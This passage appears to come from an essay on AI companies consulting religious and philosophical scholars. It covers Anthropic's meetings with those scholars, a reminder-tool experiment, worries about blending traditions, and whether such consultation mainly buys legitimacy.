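Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, attended a meeting that included Christians from several denominations. She told Fauria that the company first explained its models in plain terms and that the religious leaders then responded. The questions ranged from whether humans have souls to whether eight-year-olds should use a chatbot to learn to read. She was impressed by how seriously the staff engaged with religion.

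The Salt Lake Tribune's *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026) draws on interviews with 20 of the religious and philosophical thinkers involved. Many had to sign agreements not to reveal Anthropic's unpublished research, and the company required them to keep key parts of many conversations confidential. A company has good reasons to protect its research, but if participants can't discuss what they heard, they can't easily compare notes with other groups or tell their own communities what advice they gave.

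The meetings also seem to have changed the scholars' views. According to The Salt Lake Tribune, many arrived sceptical that AI models might have feelings or awareness, and many left ready to take the question seriously. At least a few came to accept the idea. Anthropic's leaders were already unusually open to it, so the scholars' change of view is not evidence that the company learned from religion.

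There is less evidence of influence in the other direction. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that religious and ethics leaders helped make Claude's constitution. Anthropic says it sought feedback from people in different fields and traditions while writing the document, but it does not say which passages changed as a result.

Participants told Scientific American that the meetings in late March 2026 were meant to help refine the constitution. Anthropic had already published the new constitution in January, so any effect would appear in a later version. In May, the company said only that it hoped the conversations "might inform" the constitution, the values it trains Claude to have, and the behaviour it tests. It does not seem to have published an account linking later changes to particular advice.

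Anthropic describes one experiment that came out of a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation. They discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience when someone is under pressure to act against their values. The company then gave Claude a tool it could call during a task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude often used it just before consequential actions, and rates of misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal evaluations.

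Anthropic has not yet separated the effect of the reminder from that of pausing to reflect. It could do so by giving some copies of the model a tool that returns a neutral message of the same length. If those copies improved just as much, the pause would explain the result rather than the content of the ethical advice.

### Whether mixing traditions dissolves them

Paolo Carozza, the legal scholar on Meta's Oversight Board, accepts that a living tradition can absorb ideas from others. He told Fauria that this happens organically and over time, whereas AI often "just throws it all together" and so doesn't make sense of any of it. The result might drift towards a middle position or favour Western religions.

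Anthropic says that its work "isn't about aligning our models with any one tradition's worldview". It says one of the constitution's principles is that Claude should draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour. This answers the charge that the company will favour one faith, but not Carozza's worry about what happens to all the traditions when a company combines them.

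The mentor experiment shows how this can happen. In many religious settings, a mentor knows the person, shares their way of life and can hold them accountable for years. The tool kept only the reminder. A monk who had spent decades with a spiritual director might not recognise that relationship in a few lines of text, though the reminder may be all a model needs, and Anthropic does not claim to have reproduced a religious practice. The short version of the Senegalese criteria raises a similar concern because it omits the one criterion that called for Islamic context.

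Carozza's worry applies differently to a chatbot's explanations and its actions. If the father's family asks how their tradition regards truth-telling, the chatbot can describe that tradition in its own terms and keep it separate from others. But when the father asks whether he is dying, the chatbot can respond in only one way, so it may have to blend traditions, or the hospital may have to choose one tradition's answer over another's.

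Researchers could test whether explanations are losing what is distinctive about each tradition. They could ask a model how a Catholic, a Sunni Muslim, a Buddhist and a Confucian adviser would each counsel the family, remove the names, and ask members of each tradition to pick out their own. People who guessed at random would be right 25% of the time. If people succeeded 80% of the time with one model and 50% with its successor, Carozza would have good evidence for his worry. Researchers would need to check the quality of the advice separately, because people can easily recognise a crude stereotype of their own tradition.

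### Whether consultation mainly buys legitimacy

OpenAI says a key goal of its exercise is to increase the legitimacy of how it shapes its models' behaviour. A company can fairly earn trust by giving people influence, but critics can reasonably object if it gains the trust without giving up any influence. It therefore matters who decides, whether the company explains why it rejects suggestions, and whether participants can judge the result.

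| Exercise | Who made the final decision | Published reasons for refusals | Did participants judge the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Anthropic, working with the Collective Intelligence Project | A general rule on support across groups | No such round in the published method |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | OpenAI's internal review | Yes, briefly, for two requests | Some ranked new answers, but not the changes to the Model Spec |
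| Anthropic's religious consultations | Anthropic | None found | None reported |
| Meta's forums | Meta | None found | None reported |
| Weval | The developer of each model | None found | New samples respond in later dialogues |

The companies kept the final decision in every case. This is defensible for safety rules, since 1,000 people without access to security information shouldn't be able to remove a safeguard by vote. It is harder to defend when the question is how a chatbot should talk about someone's faith, because companies have no special knowledge of religion.

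Consultation has led to some changes. The disability principle, the new wording on political content and mute assist are all documented, and Anthropic's reminder tool is a documented experiment. But the changes are small, and none clearly required a company to give up something it wanted. The requests OpenAI refused would have loosened its rules on sensitive content. Commercial interest doesn't explain those refusals well, because personalised political content and erotica could both have attracted paying users.

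A company's reputation can improve before a panel's advice has any visible effect on its AI. Sullivan told Business Report in spring 2026 that a year earlier she would not have described Anthropic as a company that cares about religious ethics, and added, "That's changed." She based this on how she saw Anthropic listen at the meetings, so it may well be a fair judgement of the company's sincerity, but no one outside the company could yet see what the advice had changed in Claude.

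Counting accepted recommendations would not show the panel's influence either. Suppose the hospital's panel makes 20 recommendations and the hospital accepts 15. If the hospital had already planned 13 of those, the panel changed only two things. To show which changes came from the panel, the hospital would have to publish its draft rules before the panel meets.

The hospital could then list what happened to each recommendation, explain why it rejected any of them, and invite the same panellists back to try the finished chatbot. They would need to see conversations as well as the rules. The woman who wrote in Arabic could tell the hospital whether the chatbot asked her a sensible question and took her answer into account.
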